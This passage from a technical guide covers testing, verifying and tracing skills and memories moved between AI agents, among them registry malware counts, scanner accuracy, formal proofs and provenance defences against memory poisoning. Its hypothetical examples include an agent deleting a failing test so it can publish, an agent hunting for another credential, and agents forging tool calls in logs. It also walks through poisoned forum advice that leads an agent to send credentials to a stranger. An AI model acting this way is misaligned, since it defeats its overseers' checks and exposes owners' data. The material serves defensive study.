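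Yan and colleagues conclude that the proxy tests match real outcomes closely enough to control skill generation on their own. That may be reasonable for improving drafts, since Opus 4.6 scored 43.6 per cent on SkillsBench with the complete OpenSkill process, compared with 25.5 per cent without skills. But a 43 per cent rate of false approvals is far too high for an acceptance test. The owner could use proxy tests to reject bad skills early and have a person check a sample of the outputs that pass.

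The same paper shows why the sending agent's results matter. Yan and colleagues gave four weaker models skills that Opus 4.6 had produced with three methods. Skills from OpenSkill and Memento helped, but the models scored lower with skills from AutoSkill, which builds them from past interactions, than with no skills. Yan and colleagues suggest that AutoSkill's skills depended too closely on the original model. But Opus had scored 24.7 per cent with those skills and 25.5 per cent without them, so they hadn't helped the original model either.

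### When the agent keeps learning after the transfer

An inherited memory may change as soon as the receiving agent starts work. For example, *REINS*, a system for planning a car's movements, stores rules such as "brake if a collision is less than two seconds away". When no stored rule fits, a language model proposes one. The system then predicts the next few moments of traffic and accepts the rule only if its safety conditions hold throughout.

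Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, built a rule memory from recordings of real German traffic and moved it to a simulated highway. They measured the collision rate (CR), the share of episodes with at least one contact, after 1,000 episodes:

| Starting rules | Frozen | Learning continued |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited from real traffic | 11.20% | 6.21% |
| Built for the simulated highway | 9.63% | 5.67% |

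When no new rules could be added, the inherited rules did worse than the native ones. With continued learning, the gap shrank to about half a point. Early on, the system found no adequate rule in 86.2 per cent of cases, so most of the recovery came from new rules that had passed the check. The planner and its software stayed the same while the traffic changed, so the experiment doesn't show that rules can move between different agents. Cui and colleagues also didn't test a version that started with an empty memory, so the inherited rules may have contributed little.

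For an acceptance test, the difference between the columns matters most. A test of a frozen memory doesn't cover the rules the agent adds later. If the agent keeps learning, new entries need their own check before they are stored, and the owner should repeat the full test periodically.

### What stays open, and when to test again

A test covers only the kinds of tasks it includes. If the release agent breaks no limits on any of the 40 tasks, as many as 7 per cent of similar tasks could still cause a violation, at 95 per cent confidence. Running each task five times doesn't lower that figure much, for the reason given above. Tests for rare harms need to include tasks that deliberately provoke them.

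Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Kaplan could not rule out that this had affected the results, but found no sign of it, since the most test-like questions showed at least as much change as the others. Test tasks that look like ordinary work reduce the risk.

The result also applies only to the agent that took the test. These changes call for a new one:

| Change | What may go wrong | What to rerun |
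|---|---|---|
| Model, or its settings | The agent reads the same skill differently | The full comparison |
| Harness or tools | A step fails, or the harness no longer loads the skill | The inherited-skill arm first, then the rest if its score moves |
| Permissions | The agent can do things that were impossible during the test | All limits, under the new permissions |
| Skill or memory | A correction for one task breaks another | The full comparison, on fresh tasks |
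| Kind of work | The old tasks no longer represent the job | The full comparison, on new tasks |

Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites researchers who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same name in OpenAI's programming interface, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for detecting declines in agent performance, opens with a scenario in which an update cuts an agent's accuracy from 93 to 71 per cent and the team finds out from customer complaints. A small set of tasks run weekly could catch a fall that large, but not one of 5 points.

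A model also needs a new test when its owner changes how much it reasons before answering. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as that share rose. An owner who tests the release agent with full reasoning and later shortens the reasoning to save money therefore can't rely on the earlier result.

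## Checking that an inherited skill is safe

The only safety rule in the release agent's acceptance plan is never to publish after a failed test. An agent could follow that rule in every run and still upload customer data or damage another team's package. The sending agent may have used the skill for a year without causing harm, but its record covers only one model, one set of tools and one set of permissions.

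The new agent may have broader permissions than the agent it inherited the skill from. Suppose the first agent's credential let it publish only one package, while the second agent's covers every package the company owns. If the first agent gets the package name wrong, it gets an error message, but the same mistake by the second agent sends the wrong files to another team's users.

The new model may also interpret the same instructions differently. For example, the release skill ends by telling the agent to install the new version in an empty environment. The first agent always created a new environment, but another agent might empty one that a colleague is using.

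Robots raise the same problem. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed safety research on robots that handle objects over many steps. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, because a valid plan can still lead to a dangerous movement. One research direction they propose is "embodiment-aware revalidation", which means checking safety again with the robot's body in mind. For example, the humanoid that Sun and colleagues tested shifted its body whenever its arms moved, and a collision test on the original robot would probably have missed this.

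Kim, Park and colleagues also separate formal guarantees from statistical and empirical evidence, which helps a new owner decide what evidence to keep. A proof about a script still holds in another agent if the script is the same and the new harness meets the proof's assumptions. A measured failure rate does not carry over, because the new model may fail more often. Past incidents remain useful as test cases.

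### How common unsafe skills are

The risk is greater if the skill comes from a public collection, where the sender is a stranger. Two 2026 studies of the same registries reported very different shares of unsafe skills, about one in four and less than one in 500, largely because they counted different things.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, analysed 31,132 skills collected from two registries in December 2025. Their software found at least one "vulnerability" in 26.1 per cent. The term covered malicious code, careless code and patterns that could enable harm even without malicious intent, such as a dependency with no fixed version. Only 5.2 per cent of the skills had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers took as a strong sign of malicious intent. Skills for security testing had the highest rate of vulnerabilities, 67.4 per cent, partly because legitimate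 security tools do many of the things that attacks do.

In a validation test, 86.7 per cent of the skills the software flagged had a vulnerability, and it found 82.5 per cent of the vulnerable skills. Correcting the headline figure of 26.1 per cent for false alarms and missed vulnerabilities gives 0.261 × 0.867 / 0.825, or 27.4 per cent, so the headline figure is reasonable for such a broad definition.

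*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers skills collected from the same two registries a month later, but counts only those with harmful behaviour and signs of intent. The researchers searched 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns and ran the 4,287 matches in isolated containers that held fake credentials. Of these, 762 set off at least one alarm, and manual review confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16 per cent of the collection. This is about a thirtieth of the share with high-severity patterns in the earlier study.

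The 0.16 per cent figure is a minimum, because the researchers never ran the other 94,093 skills and stopped each run after 60 seconds. But *MalSkills* (2026) reports a similar share. Its detector flagged 620 skills in a collection of about 150,000, and two reviewers confirmed 400 of them as malicious, roughly 0.27 per cent of the collection.

A few attackers can change these rates considerably. One was responsible for 54.1 per cent of the 157 malicious skills. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a count by Koi Security on ClawHub, the marketplace of the open-source agent OpenClaw, which found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12 per cent. Of the 341, 335 came from a single campaign. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a similar concentration among 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. A scanner that does well on such a sample may therefore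 have been tested on only a few kinds of attack.

The low figures are a better guide to how often strangers intend harm. The high one still matters to an owner, because careless code that was harmless under the first agent's narrow permissions may do damage under wider ones.

### What a scanner's verdict is worth

Skill scanners search a skill's text and code for signs of danger, using fixed patterns, a language model or both. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Or Not*, compared five of them on 27,111 skills from the registry Skills.sh:

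| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,709 | 69.0% |
| One | 6,032 | 22.2% |
| Two | 1,629 | 6.0% |
| Three | 540 | 2.0% |
| Four | 168 | 0.6% |
| All five | 33 | 0.12% |

All five scanners passed 69 per cent of the skills, so they agreed on most of the collection. But when one scanner raised an alarm, the others usually didn't. An owner who rejected every skill with an alarm would lose almost a third of the collection, while one who rejected only the skills that all five flagged would lose 0.12 per cent.

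This is partly because the tools examine different evidence. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) covers 206 skills that ClawHub had judged malicious. The scanner SkillSpector, which mainly examines a skill's instructions and capabilities, found no problem in 192 of them, presumably because the evidence was in bundled code or in the skill's origin. For 24.3 per cent of the 206 skills, no scanner found anything, and the registry relied on the skill's origin, metadata and moderation records.

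Scanners also raise many false alarms. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills. Cisco's scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. With a language model added, it caught fewer malicious skills (68) and flagged more harmless ones (40).

False alarms are a bigger problem when few skills are malicious. In the study by Holzbauer and colleagues, Cisco's scanner flagged 14.04 per cent of the skills it checked on Skills.sh. If 0.16 per cent of the skills there are malicious, as in the count by Liu, Chen and colleagues, 10,000 skills would include 16 malicious ones and produce 1,404 alarms. Even if the scanner caught all 16, only about one alarm in 88 would point to a malicious skill.

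A clean scan isn't reliable either. *After the Party* (2026) compared three scanners on 61,990 OpenClaw skill listings and then audited a sample. An estimated 24 per cent of the listings that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag, though most flags in this study meant "suspicious" rather than "malicious". On *MalSkillBench*, which combines real and generated attacks, one scanner caught 98.4 per cent of the malicious skills and another caught only 8.7 per cent.

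Checking the surrounding code can reduce false alarms. For 2,887 skills flagged by two scanners, Holzbauer and colleagues had a language model compare each skill with the rest of its repository. Only 15 (0.52 per cent) still looked suspicious. This doesn't prove the others harmless, because the model was given only short extracts and an attacker could build a convincing repository around a bad skill. Two reviewers also checked 18 of the flagged repositories and judged them all benign. But if 15 per cent of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would contain none about 5 per cent of the time.

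A clean scan shows that the files matched no warning sign on the day they were scanned. It doesn't protect against a harmful step that looks like ordinary work, or against later changes to the files. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills that pointed to seven repositories whose abandoned names a stranger could have taken over.

### Working out what a skill can reach

An owner can also check what a skill is able to do, whatever its author intended. Bhardwaj built SkillFortify, a tool that checks this without running the skill. It estimates the level of access the skill needs (none, read, write or admin) and compares it with the level the skill declares.

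The analyser uses abstract interpretation, which replaces exact values with summaries. If a script saves a file to a folder under a name the user chooses, the analyser records that the script may write anywhere in that folder, so it doesn't have to try every possible name. No run can exceed the declared access if the summaries cover everything the script could do and fit within the declaration. If the release skill declared only reading files and publishing to the registry, the analyser should flag `check_build.py`, because building a package also writes files. The owner could then correct the declaration.

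Bhardwaj proves the guarantee for skills that fit SkillFortify's model, and the limits hold at run time only if the harness enforces them. In a test with 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify flagged none of the harmless ones. Its F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 96.15 per cent, so it must have missed 20 of the malicious ones. Tracing the flow of information found no malicious skill that simple pattern matching missed. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence of how much the formal analysis adds to an ordinary scanner.

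Even a perfect analysis of what a skill can access doesn't show whether the skill uses that access well. For example, a release skill has to read the project's files and send files to the registry, so it could include a file of passwords in the package without exceeding the access it declared.

### Four levels of verification

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes labelling each skill with one of four levels. The harness uses the label to decide when a person must approve an action the harness can't undo, such as publishing a package or sending a message.

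| Level | What somebody has checked | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Every irreversible action |
| Declared | A trusted reviewer has read the skill and vouches that it stays within its listed capabilities | Irreversible actions outside the list |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test that compares the log with what really changed | As above, but the harness repeats the comparison during use and stops if it fails |
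| Formal | Software has checked a proof that the skill stays within the list | As for a tested skill |

A signature alone doesn't raise the level, because it shows who endorsed a file, not how it behaves. The owner sets the level before a session starts, and the agent can't change the skill or its label while working.

Metere argues that busy people who are asked to approve every action soon do so without reading. The labels let them focus on skills that nobody has checked. The declared level carries the most risk, because one reviewer's judgement removes most of the human approvals. That reviewer may have missed something, or may have interpreted an instruction with a different model in mind.

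The test for the third level uses a two-way criterion:

```
changes that really happened = changes the log records as approved and done
```

Both sides list each change as an operation and its target, such as "publish 2.4.0", and the lists must match exactly. A few cases show how the release agent would fare:

| What happened | What the log records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4.0 appeared | Published 2.4.0 | Pass |
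| 2.4.0 appeared and 2.3.2 vanished | Published 2.4.0 | Fail: a change without a record |
| Nothing | Published 2.4.0 | Fail: a record without a change |
| 2.5.0 appeared | Published 2.4.0 | Fail: the wrong target |
| 2.4.0 appeared with a file of passwords inside | Published 2.4.0 | Pass |

Metere acknowledges the limit in the last row. The criterion compares targets, not contents, so it can't detect when an agent takes the right action with the wrong files. It also can't detect an agent that reads private data and passes it on through a channel outside the log, because nothing the tester watches has changed.

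Metere tested the criterion in 27,000 simulated runs. Agents with roles such as "cleaner" proposed deleting or editing files, and in four-fifths of the runs Metere planted a fault, such as a change outside the log. The criterion caught every fault and raised no false alarms. That isn't surprising, because all four kinds of planted fault make the two lists differ by definition. The simulated approver also accepted every request, so agents could delete files and still pass. The test shows that the comparison works as designed, but not that a skill that passes is safe.

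In a second test, ten families of language models wrote 4,816 attacks, and the open-source version of Metere's framework blocked 76.3 per cent of them. Metere, whose company develops the framework, says the missed messages did not contain a working attack.

### A proof that a skill stays within its limits

When Metere first described the formal level, no method existed for reaching it. A later paper, Metere's *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), proposes one that treats the scripts and the model separately. Scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyser can calculate the most they could do. Nobody can do this for a language model, so the proof assumes that the model might request anything and relies on the harness to refuse what the skill hasn't declared. With *D* as the set of declared capabilities, the argument is:

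```
everything the scripts could do                ⊆ D
every model request the harness will carry out ⊆ D
therefore, everything that gets done           ⊆ D
```

Finally, a solver searches for any series of up to about 100 tool calls in which the log would not match the real changes. The skill's author ships the results with the skill, but the receiving harness repeats the checks so that it doesn't have to rely on the author's results.

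Metere applies the method to a skill that fetches web pages and summarises them. Its author had declared network access and permission to read files, but the analyser found that a script also saved pages to a local cache. This was probably harmless, but the declaration didn't cover it. The owner could then declare the extra permission or change the script.

The proof holds only if the analyser never misses an effect and the harness's checks can't be bypassed. The default software doesn't fully meet the first condition, because it searches scripts for known text patterns. It treats some constructs it can't analyse as capable of any effect, but it could still miss a command written in an unfamiliar way.

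The default software also replaces the solver with a search through every possible series of calls. Metere describes this search as manageable for up to eight calls and ten capabilities. Three capabilities and 100 calls would give 4¹⁰⁰ possibilities, a 61-digit number. Stronger tools can replace both parts, so an owner who receives a skill marked "formal" should ask which tools produced the result.

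### Auditing the agent against its contract

An analysis of the skill's files can't predict how a particular model will act on them. AgentTrust, which Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes, tests the complete agent. It reads the agent's declaration of what it can do, which serves as a contract, and writes three kinds of test request. For the release agent, they might be:

| Kind of request | Example | What the agent should do |
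|---|---|---|
| In scope | Publish version 2.4.0 | Do it with the declared tools |
| Out of scope | Book a meeting room | Refuse |
| Near miss | Remove version 2.3.2 from the registry | Refuse, although the topic is familiar |

A language model scores each reply from 0 to 1, and AgentTrust checks the log to see which tools the agent used. If the agent refuses a request but has already called an undeclared tool, its score for the whole audit drops to zero. If it uses a declared tool for a request it should have refused, it loses half its score for that request. An agent can also fail by skipping a necessary tool call. For example, a release agent would get no credit for saying that version 2.4.0 is available without checking the registry.

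According to Red Hat, violations cluster around near-miss requests, so these are the most useful ones to write when testing an inherited skill, especially where the old agent kept to a limit that nobody wrote down. An owner can run the same audit before and after the transfer and compare the logs.

AgentTrust tests single messages, so it can miss harm that develops over a longer conversation. It treats the tools an agent uses on in-scope requests as normal, which works poorly for an agent with dozens of tools, some rarely used. The model that scores the replies may have the same blind spots as the agent. Red Hat acknowledges these limits and gives no error rates. AgentTrust would also miss a behavior that appears only with a particular trigger, like some of the hidden traits that pass through training data, unless a test request happened to contain the trigger.

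### What 300 clean runs show

If the second agent completes 300 test releases without doing harm, the owner can calculate how dangerous it might still be. Let *p* be the chance of harm in one run. The chance that *n* independent runs are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that the test can't rule out at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce a clean test 5 per cent of the time:

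```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)  ≈  3/n
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01
```

So 300 clean runs are still compatible with harm in 1 per cent of releases. At that rate, an agent that makes 100 releases a year would have a 63 per cent chance of causing harm at least once. Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs:

| Rate of harm to rule out | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
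| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

One harmful run among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent. If the owner then corrects the skill, the count starts again from zero. As in the acceptance test, repeated runs on a few easy releases are much weaker evidence than runs on different releases.

Harm is often rare because the situation that leads to it is rare, and a tester can create that situation. Suppose the registry credential has expired in 1 release out of 200, and half the time the agent responds by searching the computer for another one. The overall rate of harm is then 0.25 per cent, and 300 ordinary test releases would have a 47 per cent chance of missing the problem. Ten tests with an expired credential would have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing it. These tests cover only situations the tester has thought of, and the owner still has to know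 how often each situation occurs to estimate the overall risk.

### Skills that are safe alone but not together

The release agent will probably have other skills installed. Suppose one reads customer support messages, which contain private data, and summarises recurring complaints, while another writes and publishes release notes. Each could pass every check described so far, because the first sends nothing out and the second doesn't look up private data. When the agent uses both in one session, it may explain a bug fix in the release notes by quoting the customer who reported the bug, with the customer's name and address.

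Metere lists capability leaks between skills among the problems that formal verification eliminates. If the support skill can't publish, it doesn't gain that ability from the release-notes skill. But the private text can still reach the release notes, because the same model reads both skills' material. Publishing the notes is an approved operation on an approved target, and the two-way criterion doesn't check their content. Bhardwaj cites a study, OMNI-LEAK, which found that data can leak in a similar way in multi-agent systems, even when each agent seems well isolated.

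Instructions can also combine badly even when no private data is involved. The release skill tells the agent to stop if a test fails. A skill for maintaining tests might tell it to delete outdated tests. An agent with both skills could decide that a failing test is outdated, delete it and publish. It would have followed both skills, and the log would show that every remaining test passed.

Liu, Wang and colleagues left chains of skills out of their study, so the 26.1 per cent doesn't include problems of this kind. Testing every combination is rarely practical. Fifty skills form 1,225 pairs, so testing each pair 300 times would take 367,500 runs, and groups of three would need more.

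Reducing the number of combinations that can do harm is more realistic. The owner can load only the skills a job needs, and keep skills that read private data out of sessions that can publish. For skills that must work together, the owner can list everything the agent may read, change and send with all of them loaded, then write tests for the worst combinations on that list. Installing a new skill changes the list, so it needs to be reviewed again even if the old skills haven't changed.

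Narrow permissions help even when nobody has foreseen a harmful combination of skills. If the release agent's credential can publish only one package and can't delete anything, the agent can't use it to remove an old version or change another team's package, whatever skills it combines. The owner can confirm this by trying both actions with the credential on a test registry. The agent can still publish the wrong content, so a person or a separate program has to inspect the files first.

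## Recording origins and withdrawing what turns out to be bad

Suppose the second agent has used the release skill for three months when its owner learns that one of the skill's warnings came from a stranger's web page. The owner needs to know who added the warning, which other files and memories repeat it, and which agents have copies. The owner can find this out from provenance records, but only if somebody kept them from the start.

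### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. Changing one character of the release skill changes its hash, and with a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same hash. If the owner records the hash of the version that passed the acceptance test, the harness can check that it is still loading that version. A hash on the skill's download page is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

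A digital signature links a skill's hash to a person's key. Ana, who maintains the skill, signs the hash with her private key, and anyone can check the signature with her public key. A valid signature shows that someone holding Ana's private key approved exactly these files. It doesn't show that she read them, or that nobody has stolen the key.

Sigstore, a signing service for software, reduces the danger from stolen keys. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) describes how it ties short-lived keys to identities people already have and records each signature in a transparency log. The log's operator can add entries but can't secretly change old ones, because the log software combines the hashes of all entries, pair by pair, into a single hash. Altering an old entry would change that hash, and anyone who had kept a copy of it would notice. If a thief signs a file as Ana, the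 signature appears in the log, where Ana can find it if she looks.

A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file came to exist. The in-toto framework defines a format for these statements, and SLSA, a set of rules for secure software builds, uses it to record where builds came from. In simplified form, an attestation for the release skill might be:

```
file:       release-package-1.4.zip, hash 9f2c...
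made from:  commit 7b1e... in the skills repository
made by:    the company's build service
signed by:  the build service
```

If the build service is trustworthy, this rules out a swap on the way from the repository to the finished archive. But if the bad warning was already in the commit, the service will copy it unchanged and sign the result. Kainan and Hershman note more generally that a valid signature doesn't show that a statement is true or complete. For the same reason, a signature alone doesn't raise a skill's verification level in Metere's scheme.

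### How a web page becomes the agent's own memory

These tools work well for files that people write and machines copy. An agent's memory is harder, because a model rewrites what it reads. Suppose the release agent runs into a registry error and searches for help. A forum page recommends sending refused uploads to a mirror, a second server that supposedly passes them on. The agent saves a short note:

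```
9 June  If the registry refuses an upload, publish through the mirror.
```

The agent signs this note with its own key, as it does everything it writes. The signature is genuine, but the note doesn't mention the forum. Weeks later, the agent finds the note during a difficult release and sends the package and its credential to a stranger's server.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, built a memory system that keeps the connection to the forum page. They compared it with a signature-only baseline, in which every entry has its writer's signature and a place in a log but no record of its sources. These are the outcomes of three scripted attacks:

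| Attack | No defence | Signatures only | MemLineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody without a registered key plants an entry | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A poisoned record of past work arrives by a normal route, and the agent signs it | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
| The agent summarises an untrusted source and later acts on the summary | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

Each cell in the table is the outcome of a fixed script, run without a language model. The table therefore shows which mechanism stops which attack, but not how often attacks would succeed in practice.

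### Labels that follow derived memories

MemLineage gives each entry a trust level: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted material, 2 for derived from untrusted material and 3 for external. It also lists the entry's parents, which are the items in the model's context when it wrote the entry. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the text. A new entry gets its level from this rule:

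```
level = the highest level among parents whose weight is above τ
```

Suppose the mirror note has two parents, the forum page (level 3, weight 0.8) and the owner's release notes (level 0, weight 0.4). If the threshold τ is 0.3, both parents count and the note gets level 3. A later summary of the note inherits its level in the same way. When the agent proposes a sensitive action, such as publishing, a gate checks the levels of the memories behind it and can block the action or ask the user. The agent can still use the note to answer a question about mirrors.

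Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of rewrites if every weight along the chain is above τ. A parent at level 2 or higher with a weight above τ gives its child at least level 2, and the same argument applies to each later link. This follows almost directly from the rule. The theorem assumes that the weights are right, and getting them right is the difficult part.

The simplest method gives a weight of 1 to everything in the context. It keeps the label for as long as the system records the parents, but it also taints entries that owe nothing to the untrusted page. Alternatively, a second model can judge each parent's influence. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge that grew less confident with every rewrite:

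```
weights over five rewrites:  0.90  0.63  0.44  0.31  0.22
```

With τ at 0.3, the label disappears at the fifth rewrite. MemLineage then treats the entry as fully trusted, its default for any entry with no parent above the threshold. A lower τ would keep the label but would also taint more harmless entries.

An attacker can exploit this default. In further scripted tests, one attack succeeded when the agent saved a note without recording its parent, and another succeeded when trusted sources in the context pushed the untrusted page's weight below τ. Stricter settings stopped both attacks.

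### What the labels cost in blocked work

With its default settings, MemLineage allowed all four legitimate workflows that Ouyang and Hou scripted, while a design that withholds all recalled memories allowed none. One of the stricter settings blocked one of the four, because it refuses any sensitive action that depends on a memory without parents, even if that memory is an instruction the user saved directly.

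A harder test is a task that mixes trusted and untrusted material, such as paying a genuine bill while a stranger's note is also in the context. A gate that checked the context as a whole blocked all 13 such actions. When it checked each value separately, such as the recipient of a payment, it let 9 of them go ahead, sometimes after replacing an attacker's value with one from a trusted source. Computing time is a much smaller concern than the blocked actions, since checking and labelling eight retrieved entries took about 0.7 milliseconds.

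The tests with real models are small. GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with MemLineage. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 20. GPT-5.2 never took the harmful action, with or without the defence.

Ouyang and Hou also set up an agent to trust whatever its tools returned and gave it six banking tasks. The attack succeeded in all six without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The agent completed two of the six legitimate tasks without a defence, two when the gate only refused, and four when the gate substituted trusted values. But those trusted values came from the benchmark's answer key. A real system would have to get them from a source it can authenticate, such as the bank's invoice records.

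### Matching a memory's authority to the action

Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, call the forum-page problem "provenance laundering", because rewriting makes a stranger's text look like the user's own history. Their defence, PPMF, doesn't estimate how much each source influenced a memory. Instead, each claim in a memory has at most the authority of its least trusted source, on this scale:

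```
unknown < external < trusted tool < user history < user-confirmed < system
```

External authority is enough for an agent to read something, and user history is enough for it to navigate to a page. To buy something, change a credential or cause any other outside effect, it needs a claim that the user has confirmed.

Before such an action, PPMF looks for the memories that each detail of the proposed tool call came from. In the release example, it would trace the mirror's address to the note, and the note to the forum page, so the agent could mention the mirror but not publish to it. Only a confirmation that the platform recorded for this target can raise the note's authority. An unrelated memory that the user has confirmed wouldn't raise it, and neither would a sentence in the note claiming that the user approved the mirror.

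In one test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote the memories for 30 attacks and for 12 legitimate actions that a user had confirmed:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 0% |
| Content filter | 20.0% | 50% |
| Gate without reliable provenance | 0% | 100% |
| PPMF | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows largely from the design of the test, because the attacks were actions that no user had confirmed, and PPMF blocks exactly those. On another set of tasks, the agent completed all 24 legitimate actions with PPMF but only one without a defence. A gate can only stop actions, so something else must have differed between those conditions, perhaps how the models wrote the memories.

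The tests with faulty records are more informative. When 20 per cent of the provenance was missing, no attack succeeded, but only 81.4 per cent of legitimate actions went through. When 10 per cent of confirmations were forged, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, and when the risk labels were lowered on 10 per cent of actions, 11.2 per cent of attacks succeeded. PPMF therefore seems to fail roughly in proportion to the number of false records.

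Some legitimate actions also failed because the agent's search missed a confirmation, which the gate then couldn't take into account. With 20 distracting memories in the store, 79.4 per cent of legitimate actions succeeded when the agent retrieved ten memories and 99.0 per cent when it retrieved twenty.

All these tests counted only actions a user had already confirmed, so they leave out the work of confirming. If the release agent relies on a memory to choose where to publish, the owner has to approve that destination first. Xu and colleagues did not measure how soon people tire of such requests, but they suggest confirmations with a limited scope. For example, the owner might approve publishing one package to one registry until the end of the year.

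When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories, only 8.3 per cent of attacks on a set of office and banking tasks succeeded, but 99.0 per cent of the malicious cases left a memory that presented outside content as the user's own. This matters particularly to an owner who is about to change models, because the next model might follow bad advice in the store that the current agent mostly didn't.

### Carrying the record to another system

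Labels protect the receiving agent only if its harness receives them and acts on them. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes Ravindran's 2026 proposal, Portable Agent Memory, as a way to move structured memories, with their provenance and access limits, between different kinds of agents and to verify the result. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't establish whether the receiver can safely act on what it adopts. For example, the mirror note could arrive intact, with the forum page correctly listed as its source, in a harness that never checks sources before publishing.

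It also matters whether a status applies to a whole entry or to each claim in it. *MELD* (2026), a protocol for merging agents' memories, describes Google Cloud's Open Knowledge Format as having fields for provenance, trust and lifecycle, but with one lifecycle per concept. An entry on registry errors with nine good claims and one bad one would therefore have a single status. MELD gives each claim its own status and period of validity, so an owner could retire the advice about the mirror and keep the rest.

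*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes signed credentials for skills. A skill's distributor issues the credential to one named agent, and no other agent can use it. That agent also has an identity card that covers its developer, code, operator and place of deployment. Before working with the agent, another party can check who issued the credential, whether it is current and whether the skill's permissions fit within the agent's limits.

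This separates having a skill from having the right to claim it. The owner of the second release agent could copy the folder quickly but would need a new credential from the distributor. That would be a good time to rerun the acceptance test, because a credential issued without that test shows only who issued it. Zou and colleagues describe their work as a positioning paper and leave performance tests and detailed proofs for later.

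Kainan and Hershman start from the finished work instead. A commit shows what changed in the code, but not which model, tools or instructions produced the change. Under their proposal, the agent's software signs a statement when somebody makes a commit. The statement links the commit to the logs of all the agent sessions that affected it, and names the software and the responsible person. If a skill later turns out to be bad, the owner could search for commits from sessions that had loaded it.

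That search could miss some, because the field for policies, guidelines and other inputs is optional. The logs may also contain false entries. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The review found faked tool calls in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. They therefore want the logs stored where the agent can't reach them. Both work at JFrog, which sells software for managing and distributing packages, and they describe the design but don't report any use of it.

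Tests of complete provenance records are also lacking. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works, and none of the benchmarks it catalogued tested the whole chain from source to action. It also found few reports of logs that reveal tampering. The reviewers found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some.

### Who may continue the agent

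After a transfer, the original release agent may still be running with the same memories and a working credential. If both agents then try to publish version 2.4.0 from different code, the registry will keep whichever arrives first.

Zhao and Zhao argue that copying an agent's memory doesn't copy its authority to act. In their procedure, the owner stops the old agent from taking new work and raises a number that stands for the current authority. The new host loads a saved copy, checks the identity, memory and code, and takes a higher number before starting work. Cooperating software then rejects any request with an old number.

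One experiment moved an agent from Codex to Muse, another AI service, and back five times. The agent finished its task at the first attempt each time, as it did in five matching runs without a move. In the wider study, all seven of the original installations refused to resume work after the handover. The results show that the agent's records survived, but they don't show that it behaved the same way on both services, because the tasks were simple arithmetic and a person relayed messages between the systems.

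The package registry doesn't check these authority numbers, so an old copy on a forgotten server can keep publishing if its credential is still valid. Zhao and Zhao acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover such copies, so the owner has to cancel the old credential at the registry.

### Working out which model taught another

A memory can be stored with a list of the records it was derived from, but a model's weights contain no list of the data used to train them. If the supplier doesn't disclose that data, the owner can only look for signs of it in the model's behaviour.

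One test is to give the same prompts to the suspected student, the suspected teacher and a group of unrelated models. If the student agrees with the teacher more than every unrelated model does, it may have learned from the teacher. With 19 comparable unrelated models, a student with no connection to the teacher would still show the highest agreement 5 per cent of the time. Close agreement can also come from training on the same public text or on the outputs of the same third model, and it doesn't show which of the two models learned from the other.

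A behavioural test can also miss a real connection. If used as such a test, Tang and colleagues' experiments on hidden preferences in very small models would have missed 3 per cent of the students that shared the teacher's model and 86 per cent of those with a different architecture, even though the researchers knew which animal to ask about.

Suppose 10 of 100 models on offer learned from a certain teacher whose architecture differs from theirs. A test that detects 14 per cent of those 10 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would produce about 1.4 correct accusations and 4.5 false ones. A company that sells access to the teacher can tell from its access logs that a customer collected outputs in bulk, but not what the customer did with them. A signed record of the training runs would be more useful to the owner of the release agent than any of these inferences, though the supplier could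 still leave something out.

### Withdrawing one bad item

Suppose the owner discovers in October that the mirror belongs to a thief. Since June, the advice has spread:

```
forum page
└─ mirror note, 9 June
   ├─ summary of twelve release lessons
   ├─ release skill 1.4
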